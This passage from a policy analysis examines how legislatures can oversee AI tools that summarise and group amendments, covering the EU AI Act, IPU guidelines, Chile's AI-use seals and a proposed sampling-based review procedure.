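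The clerk can pick the dozen amendments with the largest legal effects and write a one-line summary of each before looking at the tool's version. Sterz and colleagues explain that seeing a system's output first makes people notice evidence that supports it. Green cites experiments in which people made better use of an algorithm after reaching a preliminary decision of their own. This takes longer than skimming, and the other 288 summaries would get almost no review, but the clerk would know which ones nobody had checked.

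### The reviewer who takes the blame

Suppose the clerk approves all 300 summaries and one turns out to omit a condition that would have changed the vote. The clerk's name is beside that summary in the file. Critics of human oversight argue that the reviewer's main function is sometimes to take the blame for such errors. Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, use the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who absorbs the blame while the faulty system stays in use. The term comes from the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the rest.

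Green's example is the wrongful arrest of a Black man in Detroit after a false facial recognition match. The companies behind the technology blamed the officers who had used it. The police chief blamed a "horrible investigation", and the department disciplined the detective and the commanding officer. But the chief had also said the system was wrong 96% of the time. The officers should have investigated properly, but others with more power had decided to give them such a tool.

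Reviewers may sometimes deserve the blame. Whoever was responsible for the footnotes in the EU cybersecurity agency's report, for example, could have clicked on the links. The four conditions help to show when a reviewer is to blame. Sterz and colleagues argue that people are morally responsible for an outcome if they had the power to change it, enough knowledge, and control over their own actions. The person responsible for the footnotes probably met all three conditions. The clerk with 48 seconds per amendment did not, so more of the responsibility lies with whoever decided that one person could check 300 summaries in an evening.

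The design of the process also affects who can fairly be held responsible for a mistake. In what Chiodo and colleagues call trivial monitoring, the reviewer can only let the system continue or stop it. They consider it especially vulnerable to fatigue, automation bias and a lack of courage to say no. If the person and the AI work through a task together, exchanging questions and answers, the person has more influence and can see more of how the result was produced, but it is also harder to tell who caused an error. A clerk who has revised a summary five times with a chatbot may not remember whether they or the chatbot left out a condition.

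### Errors made without AI

People also make many mistakes when they work without AI. The caseworkers in Los Angeles got half of the questions wrong on their own. Magesh and colleagues cite estimates that 20–40% of decisions in a US workers' compensation system contain errors, and that 44% of refusals of food assistance are incorrect. Overworked officials made these decisions under rules that are often harder to apply than a committee's, but the error rates still show why an AI tool and its reviewer should not be judged against perfection.

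People also miss errors in legislation. The Affordable Care Act, the US health insurance law of 2010, contains three different sections numbered 1563, as the Supreme Court pointed out in 2015. Simple software would have found the repeated number in seconds. The bill had gone through committees, both houses of Congress and the president's office, years before a chatbot could have drafted it.

The case before the court concerned a more serious problem in the same law. The law offered subsidies for insurance bought on an exchange "established by the State", but in many states the federal government ran the exchange. A literal reading would have taken the subsidies away from millions of people. The wording was grammatical and correctly spelled, so a format check would have passed it. The court ruled six to three that the subsidies applied in every state.

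## The rules: the EU AI Act, the IPU guidelines and Chile's declarations

The committee clerk with 300 summaries to check in one evening can't extend the deadline or hire a second reader. Rules can require a parliament to provide more time or staff, but existing rules only partly do this. The EU's AI Act is binding but hardly applies to lawmaking. The IPU's guidelines are written for parliaments but aren't binding. Chile's Chamber of Deputies has a compulsory scheme, but it mainly concerns disclosure.

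### What Article 14 requires

The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, bans some uses of AI, imposes strict duties on high-risk systems and requires transparency from certain others. Article 14 deals with human oversight and covers only high-risk systems. Developers must design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The overseer must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and detect anomalies, malfunctions and unexpected results;
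- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar.

Article 26 requires whoever uses the system to appoint overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. For remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a crowd, Article 14 also normally requires two people to confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

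These duties would help the clerk, because someone would have to explain what the tool tends to miss and the clerk would have clear authority to override it. Neither article mentions giving the clerk time, though a lawyer could argue that "support" includes it.

Article 14 is less useful against specification faults. The tool that listed duties by searching for "shall" had no anomalies or malfunctions, so an overseer would have had no obvious reason to press a stop button. Knowing about automation bias may not be enough either. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, professionals who knew that their AI could lead them to discriminate followed it as often as others followed a fair one.

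Griesel and Matschak (2025), in *Legal Requirements for Human Oversight Within the AI-Act-Proposal*, trace the article back to an expert group that advised the European Commission. The group treated human oversight as one safeguard among several, so intensive testing could make up for weak supervision. This makes sense for faults that a test can detect, but if the reference answers are wrong, more testing only makes people more confident in a faulty system.

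Griesel and Matschak also find it unclear how a system meant to save money by deciding on its own can meet such demanding requirements. Parliaments face a milder version of this problem. A tool that groups 6,665 amendments in seconds is useful only if staff don't have to regroup them all by hand.

### Which systems the Act covers, and from when

A system is high-risk if it is part of certain regulated products, such as machinery, or if its intended use appears in Annex III of the Act. The annex lists uses in eight areas, including education, employment and migration. Another is "administration of justice and democratic processes", but the uses listed there concern courts, alternative dispute resolution, and attempts to influence elections, referendums or how people vote.

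As a result, the same software can be high-risk when it helps a judge research and interpret the law, but not when it helps a parliament choose laws to repeal. A chamber would normally have to comply with Article 14 when it uses AI to rank applicants for a library job, because Annex III includes recruitment, but not when it uses AI to put amendments in voting order.

Nobody has to comply with Article 14 yet. The duties for systems listed in Annex III were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus came into force less than a week earlier. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, it postpones these duties to December 2027. COBALT's *Digital Omnibus on AI* states that the transparency duties in Article 50 kept their original date.

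| Duties | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses in Annex III, including human oversight | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Transparency (Article 50) | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2026 |

### Core, quasi-core and ancillary uses

Rangone and Megale argue that the Act overlooks uses of AI that could harm democracy and the rule of law. They classify uses of AI in lawmaking, including in regulations made by government bodies, by how close each use comes to the decision.

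| Category | Examples | Safeguards they propose |
|---|---|---|
| Core: part of the decision | Drafting laws, finding laws to repeal, analysing public consultations | Oversight by experts from different fields, transparency, explainable results, public data |
| Quasi-core: between deciding and supporting | Grouping amendments, estimating a bill's effects | Transparency, public data |
| Ancillary: no influence on the decision | Transcription, translation, summaries, finding the right committee | A public register of uses |

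Consultations are a core use because software can change what the public appears to have said. The European Commission's Doris+ system, for example, helps officials analyse consultation responses. Suppose 400 farmers oppose a ban on plastic wrapping because their vegetables would spoil, and 200 supermarkets oppose it because new packaging costs more. If software summarises this as "600 businesses oppose the ban", officials may not realise that exempting fresh vegetables would satisfy most of them.

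Estimating a bill's effects involves similar choices. Germany's Federal Statistical Office has experimented with software that finds passages in draft rules affecting compliance costs. Rangone and Megale see little risk in using AI for such limited tasks, but they want people to decide how much weight to give to human life or clean air. They also warn that AI may underestimate new companies and new risks because it relies on past data.

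The ancillary category is the weakest part of Rangone and Megale's division. They include LLaMandement, the French tool that summarises amendments, because they think such tools are unlikely to affect a fundamental right directly. But a summary that a minister reads instead of the amendment influences the decision more than a group of amendments that a clerk reads in full. Whether a tool is ancillary therefore depends partly on whether people still read the original text. Rangone and Megale accept that tools should be classified by assessing their risk case by case.

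Rangone and Megale's safeguards for grouping amendments also look too light. If the software puts an amendment that says "may" in a group of amendments that say "may not", publishing how it calculates similarity would not correct the mistake, so somebody has to read the amendments. Elsewhere in the article, Rangone and Megale call the role of people key for quasi-core uses too, but they omit it from their final list of safeguards.

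They also doubt that ordinary procedure can catch AI's mistakes, even though it involves many people. The Porto Alegre ordinance only partly supports this doubt. Staff corrected "owner" to "user" without knowing that ChatGPT had written the text, but nobody corrected the misleading justification.

### How well the argument fits the Act

Rangone and Megale are right that Annex III does not list lawmaking. The Act's text supports some of their other claims less well.

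The Act requires providers of very powerful models, such as the one behind ChatGPT, to test them for systemic risks, among other duties. A parliament that builds a summarising tool on a company's model normally has to meet only the duties that apply to the tool. Rangone and Megale suggest that a public authority whose system uses such a powerful model would share the provider's duties, so the Act covers parliaments even less than they assume.

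They also write that the Act does not apply to open-source systems, which public authorities often share with one another. But this exemption does not cover high-risk systems, banned uses or the transparency duties in Article 50. If the EU added lawmaking to Annex III, a parliament could not avoid the high-risk duties by publishing its code.

Article 50 is probably the most relevant part of the Act for parliaments today. Anyone who publishes AI-generated text to inform the public on matters of public interest must disclose that AI generated it. Rangone and Megale think this could cover published laws and the results of consultations. The Act exempts text only if it has had human review and someone holds editorial responsibility for publishing it, although Rangone and Megale describe either condition as enough. A chamber that puts AI summaries of bills on its website must therefore label them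 unless they meet both conditions.

The article does not define how thorough this review has to be. A chamber might remove the label after a clerk has spent 48 seconds on each summary. Readers would then trust the summaries more, although hardly anyone had compared them with the bills.

Article 50 also requires developers to tell people when they are interacting directly with an AI system. Rangone and Megale want "interacting" to be read broadly enough to cover tools for drafting laws and grouping amendments. This would achieve little by itself, because the clerk who uses such a tool already knows that it is AI. A senator whose amendment is grouped with another would benefit more from being told that AI was used and, ideally, who read both texts.

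Article 50 also requires AI output to be marked in a form that other software can detect, but it exempts tools that only assist with standard editing. Rangone and Megale ask where such assistance ends. An editing tool might shorten "The council may publish the list" to "The council publishes the list", which improves the style but turns a power into a duty. The exemption does not cover substantial changes of meaning, so it should not apply to this edit, but someone has to notice the change first.

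### Ways to close the gap

The Commission can add uses to Annex III by itself, but only within the existing areas. Rangone and Megale doubt that lawmaking fits under "democratic processes", which they take to mean voting and public participation in decisions. All the uses now listed in that area concern courts, disputes or public votes, so the Commission would be stretching the area's scope if it added lawmaking, though others could argue that a vote in parliament is plainly a democratic process. To add a new area, the European Parliament and the member states' governments would have to change the Act.

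Even if lawmaking were listed, Article 14 might not cover every tool. The Act exempts a listed system that poses no significant risk because, for instance, it performs "a narrow procedural task" or improves work that a person has already completed. A developer could argue that grouping amendments is a narrow procedural task, but that would be much harder to argue for a tool that recommends laws for repeal.

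In March 2025, Rangone and Megale considered a new approach to risk unrealistic in the short term because the EU had just spent so much time and political effort on the Act. The EU reopened the Act in 2026, but the main changes, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), were later deadlines, new prohibitions, a wider legal basis for processing personal data to detect bias, and a larger enforcement role for the Commission's AI Office. None of these changes deals with how parliaments use AI.

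Without a change to the Act, there are four options.

- **Commission guidelines** could clarify unclear terms such as "interacting".
- **A voluntary code of conduct** could apply some of the high-risk duties to AI in lawmaking. It would need clear objectives and indicators to measure them. Rangone and Megale suggest that the IPU could take on this role.
- **National laws** could bind public authorities in one country.
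- **Self-regulation** would leave each parliament to write rules for its own systems.

Rangone and Megale prefer guidelines and codes at European level, because national rules would differ and the EU's AI Board could not review them. They suggest that a code could include a fundamental rights impact assessment, which the Act already requires of public bodies that use high-risk systems. Under such a code, a parliament would have to write down whose rights a mistake could affect before it used AI to search for laws to repeal. If the list included disabled employees, reviewers would know to take particular care with the rule on paying for their equipment.

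### The case for leaving parliaments to regulate themselves

The best argument for self-regulation is the independence of parliament. Suppose a national AI authority answers to a minister and can order a parliament to switch off a faulty system. The opposition tables 5,000 amendments to the government's budget, and the day before the debate the authority stops the tool that staff use to group them. Staff can't sort the amendments in time, so the chamber has to postpone the debate or set aside most of the amendments unread. Even if the authority had good technical reasons, one side would suspect it of favouring the other.

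Parliaments also know their own procedures, and a chamber can change an internal rule faster than the EU can amend a regulation. The IPU already lists AI guidance or rules from the UK Parliament, Canada's House of Commons, the Italian Chamber of Deputies and the European Parliament, as well as a transparency statement from the department that serves the Australian Senate.

The main objection to self-regulation is that the people who benefit from a tool may also write its rules. A majority that wants to pass a bill quickly has little reason to worry about a tool for grouping amendments that drops too many of the opposition's. The IPU's *Risks and challenges for parliaments* advises parliaments to seek cross-party support for AI, but a majority can ignore this advice. Self-regulation is therefore more convincing if opposition members can see the error figures and have a say in whether the tool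 stays in use.

### The IPU's guidelines

The IPU published its guidelines in December 2024. The guideline on human oversight recommends six actions for parliaments and adds advice on generative AI.

1. **Assess the risks of each system.** Systems that deal directly with users need particular attention, including any risk that people will not know whether they are talking to a machine.
2. **Set rules.** These should prevent manipulation, and the form of oversight should depend on the system's risks.
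3. **Set standards and test against them.** Parliaments should write clear, measurable criteria for acceptable and unacceptable behaviour. They should also name a person or body with the authority to withdraw a system that can't meet the criteria.
4. **Train people.** Both technical staff and managers need to know how to assess the system.
5. **Report regularly.** Technical staff and managers should each receive reports that suit their work.
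6. **Review the reports promptly.** Somebody has to deal with the problems that the reports describe.

For generative AI, the IPU recommends more frequent human checks, a digital channel for user feedback, training in oversight, and careful selection of tools whose limits every user understands.

The power to withdraw a system is the most valuable item on the list. In most of the cases so far, staff could correct a single group, label or summary, but it was unclear who could stop the tool that produced it. The power works only if the chamber has a fallback, such as staff who can still sort amendments by hand. It is also weaker if it belongs to the manager who bought the tool, because withdrawing it would mean admitting a mistake. The guideline lets each parliament choose who holds this power. It does not cover what should happen to labels and groups already in use when the system is withdrawn.

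The advice on risk suits chatbots better than the tools that affect legislation. A chatbot that answers visitors' questions about opening hours would get special attention because the public uses it directly. An internal tool that labels budget amendments might get less, although its mistakes are more serious and nobody outside parliament can report them.

Elsewhere, the IPU is more cautious about lawmaking. *Risks and challenges for parliaments* advises "extremely cautious" use of AI in core legislative systems, and requires that experts validate its output and that people can audit the whole system. It recommends that parliaments first experiment in a safe environment, for example with summaries. This is sensible as long as nobody relies on the summaries. Summaries used in a meeting that decides the government's position, as LLaMandement's were meant to be, are no longer an experiment.

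### The Westminster Foundation's guidelines and the maturity framework

The Westminster Foundation for Democracy, a British public body that supports parliaments abroad, had published its own guidelines five months earlier. Twenty-two experts from 16 countries wrote the 40 guidelines in *Guidelines for AI in Parliaments* (Fitsilis, von Lucke and De Vrieze, 2024). Ten are about ethics, nine about privacy and security, seven about system design, six about governance, five about training and education, and three about artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could match people at most intellectual tasks. The experts explain why each guideline matters, look for examples and suggest how to apply it.

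Two of their principles go further than the IPU's guideline on oversight. One is that parliaments should assess the effects of AI on fundamental rights, as Rangone and Megale also recommend. The other is that a parliament should be able to explain a system to different audiences, such as lawyers and citizens. "The software grouped these amendments because their similarity is 0.95" is a correct explanation, but a citizen wouldn't learn from it that one amendment allows a fee increase and the other forbids it. Someone who understands the amendments has to explain what they would do.

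The IPU later added a Maturity Framework that parliaments use to assess their own progress. It covers governance, technical capability, organisational capability and democratic impact, each with six levels. At level 0, a few people use AI informally without controls. At level 2, a parliament runs pilot projects and is setting up its first governance structures. At level 4, it uses AI routinely across its functions, and at level 5 it helps set standards for others.

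At an online event in February 2026, the IPU polled more than 180 participants about their parliaments. Their answers split about equally between levels 0, 1 and 2, according to the IPU's *Transforming Parliaments webinar series* (2026). The IPU believes even the most advanced parliaments are usually between levels 2 and 3. The poll counted individual participants rather than parliaments, and people who attend an introduction to such a framework may not be typical.

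Manuel Pereira, the Spanish Senate's IT director, told the event that the framework had shown the Senate to be fairly strong technically but behind on governance and democratic impact. The assessment also showed that the Senate's own guidelines lacked a risk management process and measurable performance indicators. The IPU had recommended measurable standards more than a year earlier, so a list of questions may have been more effective than a list of recommendations. The Senate is now developing indicators of how people use AI, channels for reporting incidents, and a public inventory of its systems.

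Indicators of use are easier to collect than indicators of error, and a parliament could mistake one for the other. If staff made 500 AI summaries in January and 5,000 in June, the tool is popular, but the figures do not show how many summaries left out an exception.

The levels carry a similar risk, because the higher ones describe wider use of AI as well as better control. A chamber that tests a tool for ordering amendments, finds it unreliable and keeps the work with its staff has exercised control over AI, but has not moved closer to using it routinely. The IPU does not want parliaments to treat the levels as a league table, which would encourage them to mistake wider use for better control.

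### The missing numbers

The IPU's oversight guideline does not specify how many outputs people should check, how many errors are too many, or how many staff the work requires. The Maturity Framework is deliberately non-prescriptive, and the Westminster Foundation offers general guidance that each parliament can use to develop its own rules.

Two parliaments can therefore follow the same advice and achieve very different results. Suppose both use a tool that gets 5% of summaries wrong, and both have a reviewer who notices every error in the summaries they check. One chamber checks ten summaries a month and the other 100. The chance of finding no errors in a random sample is:

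chance of finding no errors = (1 − error rate)^number checked

The chance of finding no errors is 0.95¹⁰, or 60%, for ten summaries and 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 0.6%, for 100. In most months, the first chamber would report that it had checked the tool and found nothing wrong, while the second would almost always find at least one error.

Without an error limit, the person who can withdraw a system has to argue each case from scratch. If six of 100 summaries are wrong, the committee that relies on them may call this unacceptable, while the department that built the tool may point out that the figure was nine last year. A limit the chamber set in advance would settle much of this argument.

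The IPU has good reasons not to set these numbers itself. It has 183 member parliaments, some with thousands of staff and others with a few dozen. A 5% error rate might be tolerable for subject labels on a website but not for the order of votes on a tax bill. A single figure would be too strict for some tools and too lax for others, and parliaments might check only the minimum. But the IPU could ask each parliament to choose and publish its own sample size, error limit and staffing for each tool. The public could then at least see whether "regular checks" meant ten summaries or 100.

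### Chile's four colours

Chile's Chamber of Deputies has chosen a simpler rule. According to *Inteligencia Artificial parlamentaria* (Wilson, 2026), the heads of its party groups approved a protocol in August 2026 that requires deputies and their teams to declare with a coloured seal how much AI they have used.

| Colour | Use of AI |
|---|---|
| Green | None |
| Yellow | Partial |
| Red | Predominant |
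| Blue | No human intervention |

According to Rey, a document in the last category, fully automated, loses its institutional value, so nobody can cite it as an official source, however accurate it is. The scheme covers every institutional document.

The rule is easy to apply, because choosing a colour takes seconds. It also gives readers information they could not reliably find themselves, since AI detectors make too many mistakes with individual texts. If deputies answer honestly, the Chamber will learn which kinds of document depend most on AI and can decide where to look more closely. The penalty for blue documents gives somebody a reason to read a text before it becomes official.

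But the colours show how much AI contributed, not how risky the result is. A lawyer might write a ten-page bill and ask a chatbot only to fill in the number of the law it amends. The seal would be yellow, even though a wrong number could make the bill change the wrong law. Another office might have AI write a ten-page history of fishing policy, then check every sentence itself. That seal would be red, although the document changes no law.

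The boundaries between the categories are also hard to draw. When Ramiro Rosário's office in Porto Alegre filed ChatGPT's bill unchanged, the bill might have counted as blue. But Rosário had written the request and decided to keep the idea of free water, so he could have argued for red. After council staff revised the bill, it might have counted as yellow. The vague exception for negligence stayed in the text throughout.

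A small human edit may be enough to take a document out of the blue category. If an aide corrects one comma in an automatic summary, a person has intervened, but the summary may still omit an exemption. The penalty therefore probably affects only documents that nobody has touched. This resembles the weakness Green found in laws against "solely" automated decisions.

Deputies may also understate the AI's contribution by calling it partial, because opponents could use a red seal to mock a bill. Rosário kept quiet about using ChatGPT for a similar reason. It is unclear how the Chamber will check the declarations, or what will happen to a deputy who uses the wrong colour.

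In *Los colores de la IA y las razones de la ley* (El Mostrador, 2026), the Chilean lawyers Rodrigo Castillo Murillo and Francisco Figueroa Ogalde propose that no AI output may by itself close a legislative controversy. This rule could matter for the Chamber's assistant for judging whether bills are admissible. In *Admissibility assistant*, its description of the tool for the IPU, the Chamber lists the need for human validation "at all times" among the challenges. It also expects that people may blame the tool for what it writes.

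Suppose the assistant concludes that a deputy's bill on school meals is inadmissible because only the president may propose such spending, and an official signs the conclusion without reading the bill. The document would no longer be fully automatic, so it would probably not get a blue seal, and the dispute would be over. The lawyers' rule would prevent this only if a signature alone did not count as a decision. The Chamber could make officials read the bill by requiring them to give their own reasons, which the deputy could challenge, though this would take longer than adding a coloured seal.

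### The same review for everything, or more where the stakes are high

Chile's scheme sets the same minimum requirements for every document, from a bill to a press release. Mark Egge, the speaker at the summit of US state legislatures, instead wanted more review when the stakes are higher. The IPU similarly recommends that the form of oversight depend on each system's risks.

A calculation supports Egge. Suppose an office has 100 hours to review 1,000 AI outputs, and a full check takes 20 minutes. If it treats all outputs alike, each gets six minutes, which is too little for a full check. If the office knows which 100 outputs concern penalties, exemptions or people's rights, it can check those fully in about 33 hours and still have time to fully check 200 of the remaining 900. The other 700 get no review, but six minutes would probably not have revealed their most serious faults.

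Rey, who had not yet confirmed the details with Egge, takes the argument to mean that less review will be mandatory as AI systems build up a track record. Reducing review on this basis is riskier, because a track record depends on how hard people look for errors. In an invented example, a tool produces 4,000 summaries a year, 160 of them wrong, and reviewers notice half of the errors in the summaries they check. Each year the office is satisfied with the tool and halves the number of checks.

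| Year | Summaries checked | Errors found | Errors not found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,000 | 80 | 80 |
| 2 | 2,000 | 40 | 120 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 20 | 140 |

The number of errors found falls by three quarters, so the tool seems much better, although it still makes 160 errors a year. The office can avoid this mistake by dividing the errors found by the number of summaries checked, which gives 2% every year. That is still half the true rate of 4%, because reviewers miss half the errors in the summaries they check. A track record also becomes much less useful when the developer replaces the model or the legislature starts passing a different kind of law.

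The POPVOX Foundation's framework, Institutional AI, always reserves voting, signing and authenticating the official record for humans, however well AI systems have performed. The foundation wants these systems to work from the parliament's own structured records. Rey considers Mauritius an early example because its National Assembly adopted a governance framework first and then built a generative AI portal on its own parliamentary data.

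With a fixed list, nobody needs to estimate the stakes of a vote or wait for evidence about a tool's accuracy. Even if software could predict every member's vote perfectly, citizens would still be entitled to representatives who cast the votes and answer for them. Authentication is a less obvious case, because software can compare two versions of a 300-page bill more reliably than a tired official, and forbidding its use would be a mistake. The foundation's rule makes more sense if it means that software does the comparison and a person certifies the text and answers for it.

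The list guarantees that somebody is accountable, but not that the text is right. In Porto Alegre, people did everything the foundation reserves for them. Councillors voted for the ordinance and the mayor signed it, but the odd effect of its 30-day deadline still became law.

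## How a legislature could organise continuous review

Existing rules leave each parliament to decide how many outputs to check, who checks them and what happens when an output is wrong. The proposed procedure below settles these points for an invented chamber. No parliament appears to have published a complete procedure of this kind, but airports, litigation lawyers and a data protection authority already use or recommend several of its parts.

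The chamber receives 5,000 amendments to its budget bill five working days before the vote. An AI tool groups amendments that seem to do the same thing and summarises each in one sentence. It puts 1,000 amendments into 400 groups and leaves the other 4,000 ungrouped. The chamber votes once on each group, so 600 amendments could lose their own vote. Twelve legally trained staff, each working seven hours a day, have 420 hours in total before the vote.

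### Full review where a vote is at stake

Staff fully check every output that affects whether a text gets a vote. A lawyer reads each of the 600 amendments beside the one that would represent its group, opens the law that both would change, and notes what each would do. If the effects differ, the lawyer removes the amendment from the group. At ten minutes each, this takes 100 hours. Ten minutes is half the time earlier examples allowed for a full check, because many budget amendments only change a sum. The chamber should time the first 50 and adjust its plan.

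A second lawyer then spends another 100 hours repeating the comparison without seeing the first lawyer's answer. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, recommends this kind of second review in its *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) for decisions with legal effects. The second lawyer could instead confirm or challenge the first lawyer's decision, but the EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) points out that separate judgements reduce the first lawyer's influence on the second.

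If the two lawyers disagree, the amendment keeps its own vote. An unnecessary vote takes perhaps 30 seconds, while a wrongly dropped amendment may never get another chance. The amendment also keeps its vote if a reviewer does nothing, whereas at HUD, the US housing department, a reviewer who did nothing let a deletion stand.

If a committee plans to reject 80 amendments as a block after reading only their summaries, a lawyer should also check all 80 summaries, because they affect the result as much as a group does.

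### Sampling the rest

Staff check a random sample of the 4,000 ungrouped amendments. They ask whether the summary states what the amendment would change in the law, and whether the tool has missed another amendment with the same or the opposite effect. To answer the second question, they read the other amendments to the same provision, because missed cases never appear on the tool's list.

Lawyers in US court cases do something similar when software selects the documents that one side must hand over. In an elusion test, they review a random sample of the documents the software left out. The law firm Sidley describes a patent dispute over neck-worn fans in which the plaintiff had to run this test because the two sides disagreed about missing emails.

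The sample size depends on how rare a fault the chamber wants to detect. The chance of finding no fault in n random outputs is again (1 − p)ⁿ, where p is the share that is faulty. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one fault, the chamber needs:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

n ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − p)

For p = 1%, n is 299, which takes about 50 hours at ten minutes per amendment. This is slightly more than necessary because the formula is for an unlimited supply of amendments. With exactly 4,000 amendments, of which 40 are faulty, 288 would be enough.

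This assumes that reviewers notice every fault they come across. If they notice only 60%, the chance that a randomly chosen item leads to a detected fault falls from 1% to 0.6%:

(1 − 0.6 × 0.01)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

The sample then has to contain 498 items, which take 83 hours.

| True fault rate | Sample if reviewers notice every fault | Sample if they notice 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 99 |
| 2% | 149 | 249 |
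| 1% | 299 | 498 |

Staff can check the sample in stages. Checking the first 100 items takes 17 hours and has a 95% chance of exposing a tool that gets 5% of its outputs wrong, even if reviewers notice only 60% of faults. The chamber would know on the first day whether something is badly wrong, and could use the remaining 398 items to look for rarer faults.

The sample also helps to estimate recall. Suppose the lawyers confirm that 900 of the 1,000 grouped amendments belong where the tool put them and, in the sample of 498, reviewers find six ungrouped amendments that belong in a group. Scaled up to 4,000, that is 48 missed amendments, or 80 after allowing for the 40% that reviewers overlook.

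recall = 900 ÷ (900 + 80) = 92%

With only six cases, the true figure could be from about 84% to 97%. The calculation also requires the results of the full review. ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution*, written for specialists in electronic evidence, warns that sampling only the unselected documents can overestimate recall, and recommends sampling the selected ones too.

### What a clean or faulty sample means

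If reviewers find no faults in the sample, the chamber can be fairly confident that fewer than 1% of the 4,000 outputs are wrong, though that could still mean nearly 40 faulty outputs.

A single fault, however, is a poor reason to abandon the tool. Even if only one output in 500 is wrong, reviewers have a 45% chance of detecting at least one fault in a sample of 498. Dimm, in *Confirming Recall Adequacy With Unbiased Multi-Stage Acceptance Testing*, makes the same criticism of tests in litigation that accept a search only if the sample contains no missed documents. These tests require less reading but often fail searches that were good enough. The chamber should therefore investigate the cause of the first fault and set a separate limit for withdrawing the tool.

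Random sampling is also likely to miss rare but serious faults. Suppose the tool misreads five amendments that abolish an exemption for disabled people. Reviewing a random sample of 498 from 4,000 gives only a 32% chance of detecting even one. Staff should therefore also pick, say, 120 amendments that concern penalties, exemptions or people's rights, which adds 20 hours. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), a proposal for checking whether AI companies' staff understand AI-written work, gives similar advice. With a 25% failure rate, 17 random audits have a 99% chance of finding a failure, but at lower rates auditors need warning signs to find problems early. It still recommends choosing some audits at random so that trends remain visible. The chamber should keep the results of its two samples separate, because the 120 hand-picked amendments will probably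 have a higher fault rate than the rest.

### Measuring what reviewers miss

The 60% catch rate is an assumption, and each chamber has to measure its own. It can do this by planting known mistakes, called seeded errors, among the outputs. If reviewers catch 30 of 50 seeded errors, their catch rate is 60%, with a margin of error of about 14 percentage points.

Airports have done this for years with threat image projection, which inserts pictures of guns, knives and bombs into the X-ray images of 1–4% of passengers' bags and records whether the security officer notices. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed about 1.2 million of these insertions, involving 728 officers at one European airport, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*. An officer's score helped to predict how well they did in covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items through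 the checkpoint. This suggests that seeded errors can measure real detection ability, at least in baggage screening.

A chamber could adapt the method in four steps.

1. A lawyer who is not reviewing the sample takes correct outputs and puts one mistake in each. One summary loses the words "only non-profit homes", for example, and an amendment that says "may not" joins a group of amendments that say "may".
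2. A second lawyer confirms that each one is really a mistake and that a reviewer could discover it from the documents available.
3. The software mixes the altered outputs with the real ones, without marking them.
4. As soon as the reviewer has answered, the software reveals the seeded error and shows the original output for a fresh check. Airports do the same, and the last step ensures that no seeded error reaches a member.

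The second step matters because planted errors can themselves be faulty. In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) tested whether 12 people with teaching experience would notice wrong scores that an AI system appeared to have given to teaching videos. The researchers had to exclude eight of their 34 planted errors, for reasons such as the experts disagreeing about the right score. The participants knew that the AI could be wrong, but they caught 44% of the remaining errors and wrongly rejected 10% of the sound scores. If the chamber's reviewers also caught only 44%, the chamber would need a sample of 680, which would take 113 hours to review.

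The mix of errors in a test strongly affects the average catch rate. With equal numbers of the spelling mistakes and rule errors from Beck and colleagues' emissions experiment, the average would be about 57%. That looks close to the chamber's assumption, but the rate for rule errors, which matter most, would be much lower. The chamber should report a separate catch rate for missing conditions, wrong groups and wrong references.

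Choosing how many errors to seed also involves a trade-off. People are more likely to overlook things that rarely occur, as Buser and colleagues explain, so seeded errors help to keep reviewers alert. But if 50 of the 548 items reviewers see contain a seeded error, they may become more alert than in ordinary work, which would make the measured catch rate too high. A lower share, spread over several bills, would give a more realistic figure but take longer.

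The results are better suited to assessing teams than individuals. Buser and colleagues found that reaching a reliability of 0.7 took about 100 events per officer, provided the images were hard enough. At that level, 70% of the variation in scores reflects real differences between people and the rest is chance. For scores that affect someone's job, they cite a recommended minimum of 0.8, which would take about 170 events by their formula. Twelve reviewers who share 50 seeded errors see about four each, far too few to score them individually.

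### Who decides what

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) divides oversight into three layers. In the first layer, people correct individual outputs. In the second, they look for patterns and change the system, and in the third, they enforce legal and contractual duties. When Gaube and colleagues applied the framework to a hiring system with two designated overseers, they found a risk that neither would feel fully responsible. The invented chamber therefore assigns each decision to one named person or office.

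| Decision | Who makes it | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Whether an amendment's legal effect is correctly described | Committee lawyers | Cannot change the tool |
| Why the tool made a mistake, and how to correct it | Data team | Cannot declare its own correction a success |
| How many errors are acceptable | A panel with equal numbers from the majority and the opposition | Cannot rule on single amendments |
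| Whether to pause the tool | Any reviewer | The debate continues without the tool |
| Whether to withdraw or restart it | Head of the legal service | Must give written reasons to the panel |
| Whether a member's complaint is justified | A senior clerk who did not check the amendment | The chair keeps the final say under the rules of procedure |

Reviewing outputs takes both lawyers and data specialists. If a tool summarises a document after reading only the first page, a data specialist can discover this but may not realise that page two contains a condition. A lawyer can see that the summary lacks the condition but may not know why. The Dutch Senate already has a small team that combines IT staff with colleagues from organisational development and the Committee on Digital Affairs, according to IPU's *Introducing the AI Maturity Framework* (2026). That team works on the chamber's use of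 AI in general, and the proposal would give such a team the job of checking outputs.

Members need a role in the procedure because they bear the consequences. In an interview with Beatriz in *AI Is an Institutional Challenge, Not an ICT Project*, Annelie Lotriet, deputy speaker of South Africa's National Assembly, describes the usual pattern: staff plan and design systems, and members are "largely on the receiving end". In the invented chamber, the cross-party panel sets the error limits before the session, watches the software draw the random sample, and sees the results before the vote. It does not decide whether two amendments are equivalent, because its members have a stake in the answer.

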